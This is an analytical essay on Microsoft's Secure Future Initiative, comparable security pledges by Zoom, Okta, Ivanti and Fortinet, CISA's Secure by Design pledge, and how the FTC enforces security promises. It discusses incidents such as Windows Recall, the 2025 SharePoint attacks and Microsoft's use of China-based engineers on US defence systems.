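Microsoft changed the wording of its objectives between 2024 and 2025. Bell had set 18 of them at 100%, but the page that tracks each objective omits the percentages. "Retain 100% of security logs" became "Retain security logs", and the promise to eliminate certain routes between tenants no longer specifies 100%. The page has 29 entries, one more than the November 2025 report counted, because Microsoft gave a network-security product its own entry. One entry about secure devices opens with a sentence about signing keys that belongs elsewhere, which suggests careless editing more than an attempt to deceive.

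Microsoft warned in September 2024 that in many cases it would "never achieve 100%" on its 100% targets, because the amount of work would keep changing. That is reasonable for a company that adds new systems every day, but it makes the July 2026 phrase "reached their target state" hard to interpret. A target state could mean full coverage or some lower level that Microsoft considers good enough. The company also reserves the right to change the objectives as threats change.

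Microsoft measures its own progress, and its published summaries mention no outside auditor. In November 2025 it mapped its work to a framework from NIST, the US standards agency. The mapping shows customers which kinds of security work the initiative covers, but nobody from NIST inspected the results. The Cyber Safety Review Board could have asked for the underlying evidence, but it has had no members since January 2025.

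The first report included a table of Microsoft's progress on the Board's recommendations. Of the 17 that Microsoft considered relevant, it marked two complete and 13 in progress, and said it was "eager to collaborate" on the other two. Smith had counted 16 relevant recommendations when he testified three months earlier. One of the two marked complete was the recommendation to consider giving new features a lower priority. Microsoft could mark it complete because the Board had asked its leaders only to consider the change.

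### Whether feature work stopped

Microsoft spread the security work among engineers who continued with other projects, rather than halting development as it had in 2002. In its first report, the company put the effort at the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers, and it later specified that they had worked for 11 months. That is about 31,000 working years, some 22 times the labor that went into the 2002 halt. Russinovich's *Building security that lasts* describes the work as spanning 14 product divisions.

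The total is hard to interpret because "equivalent" means Microsoft added up many people's partial efforts, and outsiders can't tell how much of the work its engineers would have done anyway. Still, Microsoft had just over 100,000 engineers, product managers and designers, so even half the stated amount would be a serious diversion of labour.

Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* rejects Microsoft's claim that SFI was the largest cybersecurity engineering effort in history, arguing that the company never halted work on its main products. That objection is mistaken, because an effort can be large without stopping other work. A halt would have suited SFI badly, since replacing a login system takes years and not everyone who writes Office features could have helped. But outsiders can see when a company stops releasing features, and without such a halt they have to rely on Microsoft's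 own figures to judge the size of SFI.

Microsoft's *Secure Future Initiative overview* says that "for the first year or so" the company made security a critical priority and devoted extensive engineering resources to it, and that later work has continued in planned waves. Microsoft still uses the slogan "security above all else", but this description suggests that the most intense period ended around the beginning of 2025 and that the initiative then settled into a routine, as the 2002 effort had.

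### Windows Recall

The first public test came on 20 May 2024, 17 days after Nadella's memo, when Microsoft unveiled Recall, a feature for a new line of laptops called Copilot+ PCs. Recall saves a picture of the screen every few seconds and extracts the text, so the owner can later search for anything that appeared there. Microsoft planned to start selling the laptops on 18 June with Recall on by default.

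Security researchers soon got an early version of Recall running. Kevin Beaumont, a former Microsoft employee, found that it kept the extracted text in an ordinary database that other programs could read. Disk encryption protected the database if someone stole the laptop while it was off, but not if malicious software was running under the owner's account. Another researcher, Alexander Hagenah, released a free tool that copied the records. An intruder who might once have stolen a few saved passwords could now take a searchable history of messages, bank pages and medical letters.

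Microsoft changed its plans quickly:

1. On 7 June it said that Recall would stay off unless the owner chose to turn it on, and that opening the records would require a face scan, fingerprint or PIN.
2. On 13 June it withdrew Recall from the laptop launch, five days before the sale date.
3. In September it described a new design that processes the records in a protected part of memory and lets owners remove the feature altogether.
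4. It began public testing in November 2024 and released Recall generally in April 2025, ten months late.

The delay is good evidence that the pledge was credible. Recall was a main selling point of an expensive hardware launch, and Microsoft shipped the laptops without it. The redesign also did more than patch the published attack, and turning Recall off by default must have reduced the number of people who use it.

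But the original design is evidence against it. Threat modelling should have exposed the danger, since a central record of everything on the screen is an obvious target. Microsoft still decided the design was ready to announce, though much of the development probably took place before Nadella sent his memo. The company did at least reconsider in less than a month, but it did so after a public outcry, so nobody can know whether its internal reviewers would have stopped the launch.

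Other product decisions attracted less attention. Microsoft required multifactor authentication for Azure users, which risked annoying customers whose old scripts logged in with only a password. It stopped using AD FS, the login program Harris had warned about, in its own office systems. In 2026 it changed Windows 11 so that by default it loads only drivers that have passed Microsoft's certification programme, and it offered a set of safer Microsoft 365 settings at no extra charge. These decisions sacrificed some convenience, and Microsoft could have charged for the safer settings.

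### The SharePoint attacks of July 2025

SharePoint is a Microsoft program that organisations use to store and share documents. Many rent the online version, but thousands still run SharePoint Server on their own machines. In May 2025 a researcher at a hacking contest in Berlin combined two flaws to take over such a server without a password. The contest's organisers passed the details to Microsoft, which issued patches on 8 July.

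Attackers found a way around the patches, and on 18 July the Dutch firm Eye Security noticed a wave of break-ins. Microsoft warned customers the next day and began releasing stronger patches on 20 July. By then intruders had got into hundreds of organisations. The victims included the National Nuclear Security Administration, which attackers had also reached during the SolarWinds campaign. Microsoft blamed three groups based in China, one of which used the access to spread ransomware.

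The attackers had copied each server's machine keys, which are secrets that SharePoint uses to recognise trusted data. With those keys they could return to a patched server, so customers had to replace the keys and restart the software as well as install the new patch.

The incident counts against Microsoft's engineering more clearly than against its priorities. Its programmers had two months to fix flaws that a researcher had demonstrated to them, but their patch was too narrow to fix them fully. David Litchfield had criticised Oracle for the same kind of mistake in 2005. No evidence has emerged that a manager knew the first patch was inadequate and shipped it anyway. Bell's objectives also did little to protect SharePoint Server, because the main targets for faster fixes covered cloud flaws, although customers could have taken the pledge to put security "above all else" to include older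 products.

### China-based engineers on US defence systems

In the same month, ProPublica reported that Microsoft had used engineers in China for nearly a decade to help maintain US Defense Department cloud systems. The department's rules allowed only people with suitable citizenship and security clearance to access sensitive data. Microsoft met the requirement with "digital escorts", cleared workers in the United States who acted as intermediaries between the engineers and the systems.

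An engineer in China generally described the change needed and supplied the commands, and the escort entered them into the government's system, so the engineer never logged in directly. But many escorts lacked the skill to understand what they were entering, and some earned little more than the minimum wage. One told ProPublica that they trusted the engineers not to do anything malicious but could not really tell.

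Microsoft replied that its engineers had no direct access to customer data, that escorts received training and that it had told the government about the process. But several officials said they had never heard of it, and ProPublica later reported that a security plan Microsoft gave the department in 2025 mentioned escorts without saying that they supervised engineers in China. The practice did have advantages, since a worldwide staff could solve problems at any hour and cost less than an entirely American one.

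Three days after the first article, Microsoft announced that engineers based in China would no longer support the department's cloud. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a review and called the practice unacceptable. Nobody has publicly shown that an engineer misused the arrangement. The SharePoint attackers did not need it, although ProPublica found that a team in China had also maintained SharePoint Server.

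The escort arrangement counts more heavily against the pledge than the SharePoint patch does. Microsoft chose it deliberately and kept it for more than a year after Nadella's memo. SFI's objectives include giving people only the access they need and admitting them only from secure devices, yet someone could bypass both through an unskilled escort. Microsoft ended the practice in three days, which shows that it could have done without it. As with the paid e-mail logs in 2023, the company gave up a commercially convenient arrangement as soon as the public learned of it.

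### Cloud flaws and missing logs

The most worrying cloud flaw of the period was in Entra, the business login system at the centre of the 2023 intrusion. In July 2025, Dutch security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema discovered that Microsoft's services used special tokens to act for users when communicating with one another, and that an old interface accepted these tokens without properly checking which organisation they came from. He could have created a token in his own test account and used it to pose as an administrator in almost any other organisation's tenant.

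As in the 2023 intrusion, a missing check let a service accept a credential it should have rejected. Microsoft's standard token-checking code covered 90% of the relevant tokens by April 2025, but one old interface put nearly all of its business customers at risk.

Microsoft handled the report well. It fixed the main flaw within three days, found no sign that anyone had used it, and published a CVE record even though customers had nothing to install. Microsoft had begun publishing records for flaws that need no customer action in 2024, as the Board recommended, and issued 53 in 2025 by November. Before that change, customers might never have learned of Mollema's discovery from Microsoft. Its finding of no abuse is hard to confirm, because a victim's own logs would have recorded little of an intruder's activity.

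For more than two weeks in September 2024, while SFI was under way, a fault in Microsoft's internal monitoring software prevented the company from collecting some customers' security logs, including records of logins. The fault was accidental and Microsoft told affected customers, but any who were attacked in those weeks might have no record of it. Microsoft's first SFI progress report, published on 23 September, days after the main gap ended, listed better logging as an achievement. The company's percentages for log coverage would not have revealed the problem.

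### The change of security chief in 2026

On 4 February 2026 Nadella replaced Bell with Hayete Gallot as head of security. Nadella told staff in *Updates in two of our core priorities* that he and Bell had planned the change for some time, because Bell wanted to stop running a large organisation and work as an engineer again. Bell took on a role in engineering quality. Gallot had spent more than 15 years at Microsoft in engineering and sales, then less than a year at Google Cloud, according to CRN's *Microsoft Hires Ex-Google Cloud President Hayete Gallot As New Security Chief*.

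Nadella's message was mostly about selling security products. He praised "great momentum in security", citing customer growth and Microsoft's AI assistant for security staff, and wrote that Gallot combined product building with "value realization for customers". He mentioned SFI once, crediting Bell with helping to rally the company behind it. He called security one of the company's core priorities, whereas in 2024 it had been the top priority. A short message about appointments is limited evidence of Microsoft's priorities, but the company is the world's largest seller of security software, and a head of security judged by sales has a different job from one judged by whether Microsoft's own systems are safe.

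Gallot's first large reorganisation was meant to win Microsoft some of the money that customers were spending with Anthropic and OpenAI. In July 2026 The Information reported that she had moved more teams to AI security products, such as tools that find bugs, while cutting some traditional ones, and had replaced several senior executives who used to report to Bell. The changes led to several hundred layoffs, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft’s New Security Chief Replaces Top Execs to Force an AI Overhaul* (2026). The reports relied on unnamed sources and Microsoft declined to comment, but NDTV's *Microsoft security boss Hayete Gallot reportedly leads executive reshuffle amid AI restructuring* confirmed one departure and one replacement.

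None of this shows that Microsoft weakened SFI. The chief information security officer and the deputies do much of the internal work, and AI tools that find flaws may help Microsoft's programmers as well as its customers. Microsoft's July report, *Securing our future* (2026), describes an AI system that examines a cloud service's code, settings and network together. The company's engineers confirmed more than 90% of the system's findings. Still, the reorganisation followed customer demand, while the pledge was meant to protect work that brings in no sales.

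### Executives' claims and outside views

In *Accountability, oversight and AI*, Geller (2026) reports for Cybersecurity Dive that Microsoft overhauled its approach after "years of embarrassing hacks" and that, by September 2026, its leaders were saying the initiative had worked. They are well placed to know, but they also have an interest in claiming success.

Outside specialists gave their fullest public assessments after the first progress report, in TechTarget's *Microsoft SFI progress report elicits cautious optimism* (2024). They commented before the SharePoint attacks and two years before the executives' latest claims.

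| Subject | Microsoft's claim | Outside view |
|---|---|---|
| Overall progress | The work has improved security for the company and its customers | Beaumont called it "a good security transformation start" |
| Accountability | Security affects every employee's review and senior leaders' pay | Casey Ellis of Bugcrowd praised the new structures, and Alex Stamos of SentinelOne called some of the changes "laudable" |
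| Technical results | Microsoft had removed millions of unused tenants and secured its signing keys | Stamos had not yet seen practical or technical improvements |
| Candour | A new office would improve communication after incidents | Stamos said Microsoft still owed the public a detailed explanation of the Russian break-in |

Stamos worked for a competitor and was too harsh about the technical work, since the key changes in that report were specific and important. His complaint about candour was stronger. Microsoft could have published a full technical account of how the Russian hackers moved from a test account to its leaders' e-mail, so that other companies could check their own systems. It had already finished investigating many of the details, and publishing them would have done it little harm beyond embarrassment.

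## Other vendors' promises and the 2024 Secure by Design pledge

Other software companies besides Microsoft have promised better security after an embarrassment. Zoom, Okta and Ivanti each made a pledge soon after a scandal or a break-in, and Fortinet made commitments while attackers were repeatedly getting in through its firewalls. In May 2024, three of these four companies and Microsoft signed a common pledge written by CISA. Their records help show how typical Microsoft's is.

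### Zoom's 90-day feature freeze

Zoom grew from about 10 million daily meeting participants in December 2019 to 200 million in March 2020, as the pandemic sent people home. Strangers broke into lessons and business meetings, and journalists found that calls lacked the end-to-end encryption Zoom advertised. With end-to-end encryption, only the people in a call hold the keys, so Zoom could not listen in.

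On 1 April 2020 Zoom's chief executive, Eric Yuan, announced a 90-day freeze on new features and moved all the company's engineers to work on trust, safety and privacy. He also promised an outside review and a report on government requests for users' data. Like Microsoft's development halt of 2002, the freeze had a clear deadline and involved a real sacrifice, because Zoom's rivals were competing for the same millions of new users.

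Zoom kept most of the promise. It turned on meeting passwords and waiting rooms by default for many accounts and strengthened its encryption. At the end of the 90 days, Yuan listed more than 100 new safety, privacy and security features. The report on government requests came out late, in December. Zoom at first planned to reserve true end-to-end encryption for paying customers, but after complaints it began offering it to everyone that October.

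In November 2020 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection regulator, accused Zoom of misleading users about its encryption since at least 2016. It said Zoom had kept keys that could unlock customers' meetings and had used weaker encryption than it claimed. Zoom settled and agreed to regular outside assessments of its security. The false claims predated the freeze, so they don't show that Zoom broke its 90-day promise. But they are good reason to distrust a company's description of its own security, including Yuan's list of 100 features.

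Researchers have found serious flaws in Zoom since then. At a hacking contest in April 2021, two of them took over a computer through Zoom's program without the user clicking on anything. No intrusion at Zoom comparable to the 2023 one at Microsoft has become public, though Zoom's calls are a less obvious target than a government's stored e-mail.

### Okta's Secure Identity Commitment

Okta runs login systems for other companies, so an intruder at Okta may be able to reach its customers too. In autumn 2023 a hacker entered its customer-support system and copied files that customers had uploaded for troubleshooting. Some files contained working tokens, which the hacker used against several customers. Okta first reported that the break-in affected fewer than 1% of its customers. In late November it admitted that the hacker had also taken the names and e-mail addresses of nearly everyone who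 used the support system.

Chief executive Todd McKinnon then told investors that security would come before every other project for 90 days, and Okta postponed new products for about as long. In February 2024 it followed this with the Secure Identity Commitment, a longer-term programme with four aims: to build more secure login products, strengthen Okta's own systems, help customers use the products safely and improve the industry's defences against login attacks. None of these aims has a defined end point, so the 90-day delay is better evidence of Okta's priorities than the commitment that followed.

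Okta's later statements were more specific. Its chief security officer, David Bradbury, said in The Record's *These major software firms took CISA’s secure-by-design pledge* that 91% of customers' administrators used multifactor authentication, short of Okta's own target of 100%. Publishing a shortfall is a good sign, and it gives customers a number to ask about the following year.

In July 2024, five months after the commitment, a routine update introduced a flaw in Okta's main product. Under certain conditions, someone could log in without the correct password if the username was at least 52 characters long. Few usernames are that long, but Okta had still failed at a login company's most basic job. Its staff found the flaw at the end of October, fixed it the same day and soon published it, handling the disclosure better than Okta had in 2023.

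### The Ivanti open letter

Ivanti makes network management software and Connect Secure, a virtual private network (VPN) that lets staff reach internal systems from outside the office. In early 2024 hackers used flaws in Ivanti's products to break into CISA itself. The agency had to take two systems offline, including one that held chemical plants' security plans, and officials told Congress that the breach might have affected more than 100,000 people. The Record's *Ivanti pledges security overhaul after multiple government breaches* adds that attackers had also breached government agencies in Norway.

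In April 2024 Ivanti's chief executive, Jeff Abbott, published an open letter promising customers "a new era". The company pledged to design security into every product, modernise Connect Secure, enlarge its security teams and shorten the average time it took to repair the most dangerous flaws. The letter gave no figure for the repair time and no date for the new Connect Secure. It included timetables only for lesser matters, with advice for customers on running their own equipment and plans for an advisory board due in the "coming weeks", and an AI system for answering support calls due in the "coming months".

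The letter also promised more security without promising to put it ahead of other work when the two conflicted. IT Brew's *How Ivanti CEO Jeff Abbott sees Secure by Design* (2024) quoted the company as saying it was "not necessarily slowing down". The letter could still have been sincere, since Ivanti may have hired enough people to do both.

Ivanti rebuilt Connect Secure, but the new version took until 2025. Help Net Security's *Ivanti upgrades Connect Secure with hardened system and gateway improvements* describes a newer operating system, disk encryption, checks on the software that runs at start-up, and controls that limit what an intruder can do after getting in. Those controls matter most because they reduce the harm from flaws that nobody has found yet. Ivanti also gained authority to issue CVE records for its own products, which it presented as a step in carrying out the CISA pledge.

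Attackers kept exploiting Ivanti's products while this work was under way. In January 2025 Ivanti disclosed that attackers were using another serious flaw in Connect Secure. In February it patched a buffer overflow in the same product, having judged that nobody could use it to take control of a machine. By mid-March a group with links to China was using the flaw to take control of machines whose owners had not installed the patch. CISA's *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog* also lists a 2025 flaw that let intruders bypass the login on Ivanti's phone-management software.

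The older design of Connect Secure explains some of these incidents, and Ivanti could not replace every customer's equipment immediately. Its misjudgment of the buffer overflow is harder to excuse, because it came a year after Ivanti promised to concentrate on the flaws that put customers at most risk. Microsoft's product groups had made much the same mistake in 2001, when they dismissed reports as "just a theoretical issue".

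### Fortinet's commitments

Fortinet, which sells firewalls and other security equipment, made its main public commitments through the CISA pledge and had already met several of them before it signed. According to The Record, it had eliminated default passwords, published a policy for researchers who report flaws, and begun recording the type of programming mistake behind each of its vulnerabilities.

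After signing, Fortinet turned on automatic updates for its entry-level devices and required multifactor authentication for its cloud services. Its security chief, Carl Windsor, said the automatic updates had "measurably increased" the number of customers installing patches, but gave no figure. *CISA's Jack Cable on secure-by-design pledge progress*, an article in The Record based on an interview with one of the programme's leaders, describes the change as a requirement that customers receive automatic security updates, although Fortinet claimed it only for its entry-level devices.

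Fortinet's record on disclosure is weaker. In October 2024 it privately warned some customers about a flaw in FortiManager, which controls many firewalls at once, about ten days before it told the public that attackers were using the flaw. A private warning can give customers time to protect themselves before more attackers learn of a flaw, but customers Fortinet did not reach had no warning. A year later it fixed a flaw in FortiWeb, its firewall for websites, without mentioning it in the release notes. It did not publish an advisory until mid-November, more than a month after outside researchers had first seen attacks. This delay is hard to reconcile with Fortinet's promise to CISA to provide timely public records of exploited flaws.

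Like Microsoft, most of these companies made their pledges after an attack or a scandal had frightened their customers. Their pledges, like Microsoft's, were also vaguer when they covered longer periods. Zoom and Okta each promised 90 days of concentrated work and largely delivered it, while Okta's and Ivanti's open-ended programmes are almost impossible to fail. Microsoft stands out for how much it published afterwards. None of the four issued anything as detailed as the 28 objectives and repeated progress reports of the Secure Future Initiative.

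### What signers of the CISA pledge promised

CISA began its Secure by Design campaign in April 2023 to shift responsibility for security from customers to software makers. It launched the pledge on 8 May 2024, five days after Satya Nadella told Microsoft's employees to "Do security." The pledge covers business software and online services, and signers had one year from the day they joined to work toward its goals.

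CISA had wanted firmer commitments. According to Cybersecurity Dive, industry executives resisted the original version because they feared the agency was trying to regulate them. The final text of CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge* commits signers only "to make a good-faith effort to work towards" seven goals.

| Goal | What a signer should show within a year | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
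| Multifactor authentication | More customers using it | Whether the product requires it; usage figures come from the company |
| Default passwords | Fewer products shipped with a shared password | The products themselves |
| Classes of vulnerability | Action towards a significant reduction in at least one type of flaw | Published flaws, though the company picks the type |
| Patches | More customers installing them | Whether updates are automatic; installation figures come from the company |
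| Disclosure policy | A published policy that allows outsiders to test products and promises not to sue those who do so in good faith | The policy |
| CVE records | The type of mistake and the exact product named in every record, and prompt records for serious flaws | The records, but not flaws the company keeps quiet about |
| Evidence of intrusions | Better logs for customers | Product documents and price lists |

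The disclosure policy is the only goal with a yes-or-no answer. Most of the others depend on "measurable progress", and CISA set no minimum. Suppose 10% of a company's customers use multifactor authentication when it signs and 11% do a year later. The company has made measurable progress, although 89% of its customers still don't use it. A company that had already reached 100% would have no progress to report, so CISA asked such companies to describe what they had done.

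Companies could also choose how to demonstrate progress. They could start with a few products and publish a plan for the rest. For multifactor authentication, CISA's examples include usage statistics by type of user, which would be very informative, but also a blog post and participation in groups that work on long-term standards. The pledge was flexible because a firewall maker and an online spreadsheet provider cannot take the same steps, but as a result, two reports of "progress" may have almost nothing in common.

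A signer can report nothing without clearly breaking the pledge. Companies that make measurable progress "should" document it publicly, but CISA only encourages those that make none to explain why, and they can do so privately. CISA also says it does "not enforce nor verify adherence to the pledge".

### Signers and progress reports

The first 68 signers included Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services, Ivanti, Fortinet and Okta, according to CISA's announcement. The number reached 248 in about six months. CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge Signers* later listed 267 companies, and Zoom was not among them. Bright Defense, a security consultancy that sells supplier reviews, reported 367 signers by July 2026 in *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal* (2026).

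Far fewer companies have shown their results. Jack Cable, the CISA adviser whom The Record interviewed, said in late October 2024 that "maybe 15 or so" had published concrete reports, or about 6% of signers. Most still had more than half their year left, so that figure was not yet a failure. But CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports*, the page that it set up to collect the results, lists just ten companies:

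- Amazon Web Services
- Beyond Identity
- Chainguard
- Citrix
- Cloudflare
- Fortinet
- Microsoft
- Rubrik
- Snowflake
- Versasec

Ten companies would be less than 3% of the 367 signers, but the true share is higher because the page is incomplete. Sophos, a British security company, published a one-year review measured against its earlier commitments. Bugcrowd, which runs reward schemes for finding flaws, names Tenable, Trend Micro and Vanta as having also reported publicly. Adding those four gives 14. Even if the real total were three times that, only about one signer in nine would have reported.

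The gaps on CISA's page weaken the one sanction the agency had planned. Cable said that CISA would keep inactive companies on the list of signers so the public could see who had failed to follow through. A company that published nothing in a year would stand out by its lack of updates. But the page omits signers that have published nothing, so a buyer has to compare it with the full list to find them. Even then, Sophos is missing from the page despite having reported, so a company's absence doesn't prove that it failed to report.

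### Changes the pledge may have caused

Several signers made changes that protected customers. The harder task is to work out whether they would have made them anyway.

| Company | Change after May 2024 | Other reasons for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services | Required multifactor authentication for more administrator accounts from July 2024 | It had announced the requirement in October 2023 |
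| Google | Announced in November 2024 that all Google Cloud users would have to use multifactor authentication by the end of 2025 | It had been extending the protection to its users for years |
| Microsoft | Required multifactor authentication for Azure administration, and published CVE records for critical cloud flaws | The Secure Future Initiative and the Cyber Safety Review Board's criticism |
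| Snowflake | Announced that it would block password-only logins by November 2025 | In spring 2024 thieves used stolen passwords to take data from many of its customers |
| Fortinet | Turned on automatic updates for entry-level devices | Repeated attacks on customers who had not installed patches |
| Okta | Began closing exceptions to its default settings | Its 2023 break-in |

More Amazon customers now use multifactor authentication, which makes them safer, but CISA's pledge cannot account for all of the increase. Amazon's security chief, Chris Betz, told The Record that the company was already "well aligned" with the pledge's goals on the day it signed. He also said that nearly 700,000 customers had started using multifactor authentication since April 2024, the month before the pledge began.

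Snowflake, which stores and analyses other companies' data, is a more complicated case. It joined after the pledge had launched with 68 signers. The thefts gave it an urgent reason to stop relying on passwords alone, even without CISA's pledge. Still, it set a date for a change that was bound to annoy customers with old programs, which few signers did. CISA's page lists the announcement, which shows that Snowflake planned the change but not that it completed it.

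The best evidence that the pledge itself had an effect comes from Okta. Bradbury said that while preparing its commitment, the company had found "exceptions and edge cases to some defaults" that it meant to close. The review that came with signing led Okta to look for these existing gaps. Sophos also set dates for features it had not yet built, including more logging by July 2025 and scheduled firewall updates by September 2025. According to Bright Defense, Sophos acknowledged in July 2025 that it had not fully met every goal, an admission more useful to a buyer than another company's claim of complete success.

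These examples suggest that the pledge sped up some work and exposed a few neglected areas, but that the largest changes had other causes. Cable made a similarly modest claim, that the pledge let companies make "incremental security improvements at a greater speed". Testing even that would require comparing signers with similar companies that never signed, and checking each change against plans from before May 2024.

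### Exploited vulnerabilities before and after signing

One rough way to assess the pledge is to count signatories' entries in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. Microsoft, Ivanti and Fortinet all signed in May 2024, so 2023 is the last full year before the pledge and 2025 is the first full year after it. In the table, Microsoft's first two figures and Ivanti's 2024 figure come from the threat-intelligence firm Cyble, and Microsoft's 2025 figure comes from daily.dev's summary of Cyble's later data. Figures marked "at least" are tallies of individual catalogue entries and may be slightly low.

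| Vendor | Added in 2023 | Added in 2024 | Added in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 27 | 36 | 39 |
| Ivanti | At least 3 | 11 | At least 7 |
| Fortinet | At least 2 | At least 4 | At least 8 |
| All vendors | 187 | 185 | 245 |

Critics and defenders could both cite accurate numbers by choosing different starting years. A critic could point out that between 2023 and 2025, Microsoft's new entries rose by 44%, Ivanti's roughly doubled, and Fortinet's roughly quadrupled. A defender could start from 2024, since Ivanti's new entries then fell by about a third and Microsoft's share of all new entries dropped from 19% to 16%.

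Entries from the year of signing aren't much help in judging the pledge either. Of Ivanti's 11 entries in 2024, CISA added five before the pledge and six after it. Attackers often combine several flaws in one break-in, so a single campaign can add two or three entries at once. With totals this small, that can change a vendor's trend.

The dates in the catalogue are also misleading. CISA records when it added a flaw, not when a programmer made the mistake or an attacker first used it. Cyble found that 94 of the additions in 2025 were flaws from 2024 or earlier. The oldest was an Excel vulnerability from 2007, which counts against Microsoft in 2025 but does not reflect the company's recent work. Customers also keep firewalls and VPN equipment for years, so attackers in 2025 were largely exploiting code from before the pledge.

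CISA's rules for including flaws add to the uncertainty. *Vulnerability Management Chaining* (2025) notes that the catalogue covers only publicly confirmed exploitation, so it can miss attacks on a few carefully chosen targets. Foreign intelligence services prefer such attacks. But CISA also counts attempted attacks, so an entry does not prove that anyone lost data.

Ivanti's count also depends on what attackers choose to target. Ivanti argues that government hackers target equipment at the edge of a network, whoever makes it, because it offers a route into valuable organisations. This explanation serves Ivanti's interests, but it is largely right. A VPN has to accept connections from the internet, and one flaw in it can give attackers access to an entire office network. If attackers moved from e-mail to VPNs in a given year, the count would rise even if Ivanti's programmers had improved.

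Individual entries are more informative than the totals. In 2025 CISA added a SQL injection flaw in FortiWeb, a Fortinet product meant to protect websites from such attacks. In SQL injection, text that someone types into a website reaches its database as a command. Programmers have known for decades how to prevent this, and it is the pledge's first example of a type of flaw that companies can prevent on a large scale. Fortinet had signed the pledge more than a year earlier, but it may still have kept it, because signers had to work on only one type of flaw and could choose which.

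### Arguments for and against the pledge

CISA needed no new law for the pledge, and it persuaded 68 companies to sign about a year after starting its campaign. The pledge also gave their engineers a reason to talk to one another. Cable said that about 150 people usually attended the programme's private technical meetings, where companies could discuss problems more candidly than in public. Smaller vendors without a large security staff probably gained the most from a short list of sensible goals.

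Buyers can use the list as well. Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, argued that customers would see which companies had taken the promised steps and buy accordingly, ITPro's *Nearly 70 software vendors sign up to CISA’s cyber resilience program* reported. In *Building a Secure by Design Ecosystem*, she compares software to cars before seat belts and argues that it will not get safer until the public demands it. A hospital that cannot inspect a supplier's code can still ask whether logs cost extra or what share of administrators use multifactor authentication.

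But Easterly's argument depends on companies publishing comparable results, and most have published nothing. Her car analogy also weakens the case for a voluntary scheme, because American carmakers did not put seat belts in every car until the law required it. Bugcrowd, which signed the pledge, warned about six months after the launch that it could become "another checkbox exercise" and called for annual reports from CISA and possibly regulation. Bugcrowd sells services that help companies meet one of the goals, so it would profit from stricter rules, but its complaint about missing reports was accurate.

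No one audits a signer's claims, and the pledge carries no penalty. A careless company is therefore listed the same way as a careful one, and a buyer who treats the list as a mark of quality could be worse off than one who has never heard of it. The pledge's defenders can fairly reply that companies would not have signed anything stricter. Fortinet's Windsor praised its goals as "realistic", and Bradbury liked that they were "reachable". That suits a first step, but goals that nearly every vendor finds comfortable cannot help customers much in choosing a vendor.

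On balance, the pledge was worth making, since it took little effort and led to some real improvements. It is valuable because it lets customers ask vendors specific questions. A company's signature alone is almost worthless as evidence.

### The programme after its leaders left

CISA had planned to make the pledge stricter. In late 2024 Cable said that an outside organisation would independently assess companies' progress, that CISA would publish its own reports, and that in the pledge's second year signers would have to eliminate some of the worst programming practices. He wanted an outside judge because he thought CISA should not both recruit the companies and grade them.

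The people behind these plans soon left. Cable departed in January 2025, at the end of the Biden administration. His colleagues Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek announced their resignations on 21 April, less than three weeks before the first signers' deadline. In March the software trade group BSA had asked the White House to end "quasi-regulatory actions in cybersecurity", though it did not name the programme. CISA's acting director, Bridget Bean, said the agency's approach would "evolve" but it remained committed to the principles. One person familiar with the project told Cybersecurity Dive that CISA might keep the programme in name without giving it enough resources.

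That prediction was mostly right. CISA has added about 100 signers since the list stood at 267, and it still promotes Secure by Design. In a bulletin on the *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses*, it urged developers to adopt Secure by Design practices. In July 2026 CISA, the National Security Agency and partners from Japan, Britain and the Netherlands issued guidance on handling vulnerability reports, one of the pledge's seven subjects, as Jamison (2026) reported in *CISA, International Partners Issue Guidance on Vulnerability Disclosure Programs*. But the independent review, CISA's progress reports and the stricter second-year goals do not appear to have materialised.

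CISA's technical staff strengthened the argument for the programme in August 2026 by publishing a review of vulnerabilities from the 2024 and 2025 financial years. Zorz (2026), in *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes*, reports that the review found 41.5% of entries in the catalogue of exploited flaws belong to types that have ranked among the most dangerous nearly every year since 2019. CISA blamed company culture and slow adoption of Secure by Design rather than any technical obstacle. The figure doesn't measure signers' performance, because it includes companies that never signed and flaws older than the pledge, but it shows that the familiar mistakes CISA asked vendors to eliminate still cause much of the harm.

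According to MeriTalk, Lord and Zabierek first took their work to the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. On 9 November 2026 they launched a nonprofit called the Software Safety Institute. In *Introducing the Software Safety Institute* (2026), they write that the industry's incentives "reward speed to market over customer safety", and they plan to measure the state of software security and press for market and policy changes. The new institute could supply some of the independent scrutiny that CISA never arranged, although its founders would be judging companies they had recruited themselves. At launch it was still looking for donations and for partners to help with the measuring.

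## How a security promise becomes enforceable

CISA could not punish a company for ignoring its pledge, but others can enforce some security promises. A regulator can treat a false security claim as deceiving consumers or investors, and a large customer can write a security promise into a contract. A legislature can also require security by law, whether or not a company has promised it.

### False security claims to consumers

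No general US law requires software to be secure, but a company that advertises its security has to tell the truth. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on "unfair or deceptive" business practices. Under its 1983 policy, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that affects the consumer's choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone, or that hackers got in.

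These cases usually end in a consent order, which normally lasts 20 years. The company admits no wrongdoing and seldom pays a fine for a first offence. If it later breaks the order, it can owe a penalty for each violation. The maximum was $11,000 in 2002 and $16,000 in 2015.

An early FTC case concerned Microsoft's Passport service, which let people log in to many websites with one password. Its privacy policy said, "Your Passport is protected by powerful online security." Consumer groups led by the Electronic Privacy Information Center complained in July 2001. In August 2002, seven months after Bill Gates's memo, the FTC accused Microsoft of failing to take reasonable measures to protect its customers' data. Microsoft had also claimed that paying through Passport Wallet, which stored credit card numbers, was safer than paying at the same site without it, but most customers got identical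 security either way. The FTC did not base its case on a break-in. Its chairman, Timothy Muris, said, "Even absent known security breaches, we will not wait to act."

Microsoft settled with the FTC, whose *Decision and Order* (2002) required the company to describe its security accurately, make specific employees accountable for a written security programme, and hire an independent professional to certify the programme within a year and every two years after that. No equivalent order covers the Secure Future Initiative.

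The order was weaker on openness. Microsoft did not have to publish the certificates, and it had to keep compliance records for the FTC to inspect for only five years. After that, the FTC could still demand a report, but Microsoft would write it. Marc Rotenberg, who ran the privacy group behind the complaint, called the settlement just the beginning of the FTC's oversight of Microsoft's online services, according to the consultancy Galexia.

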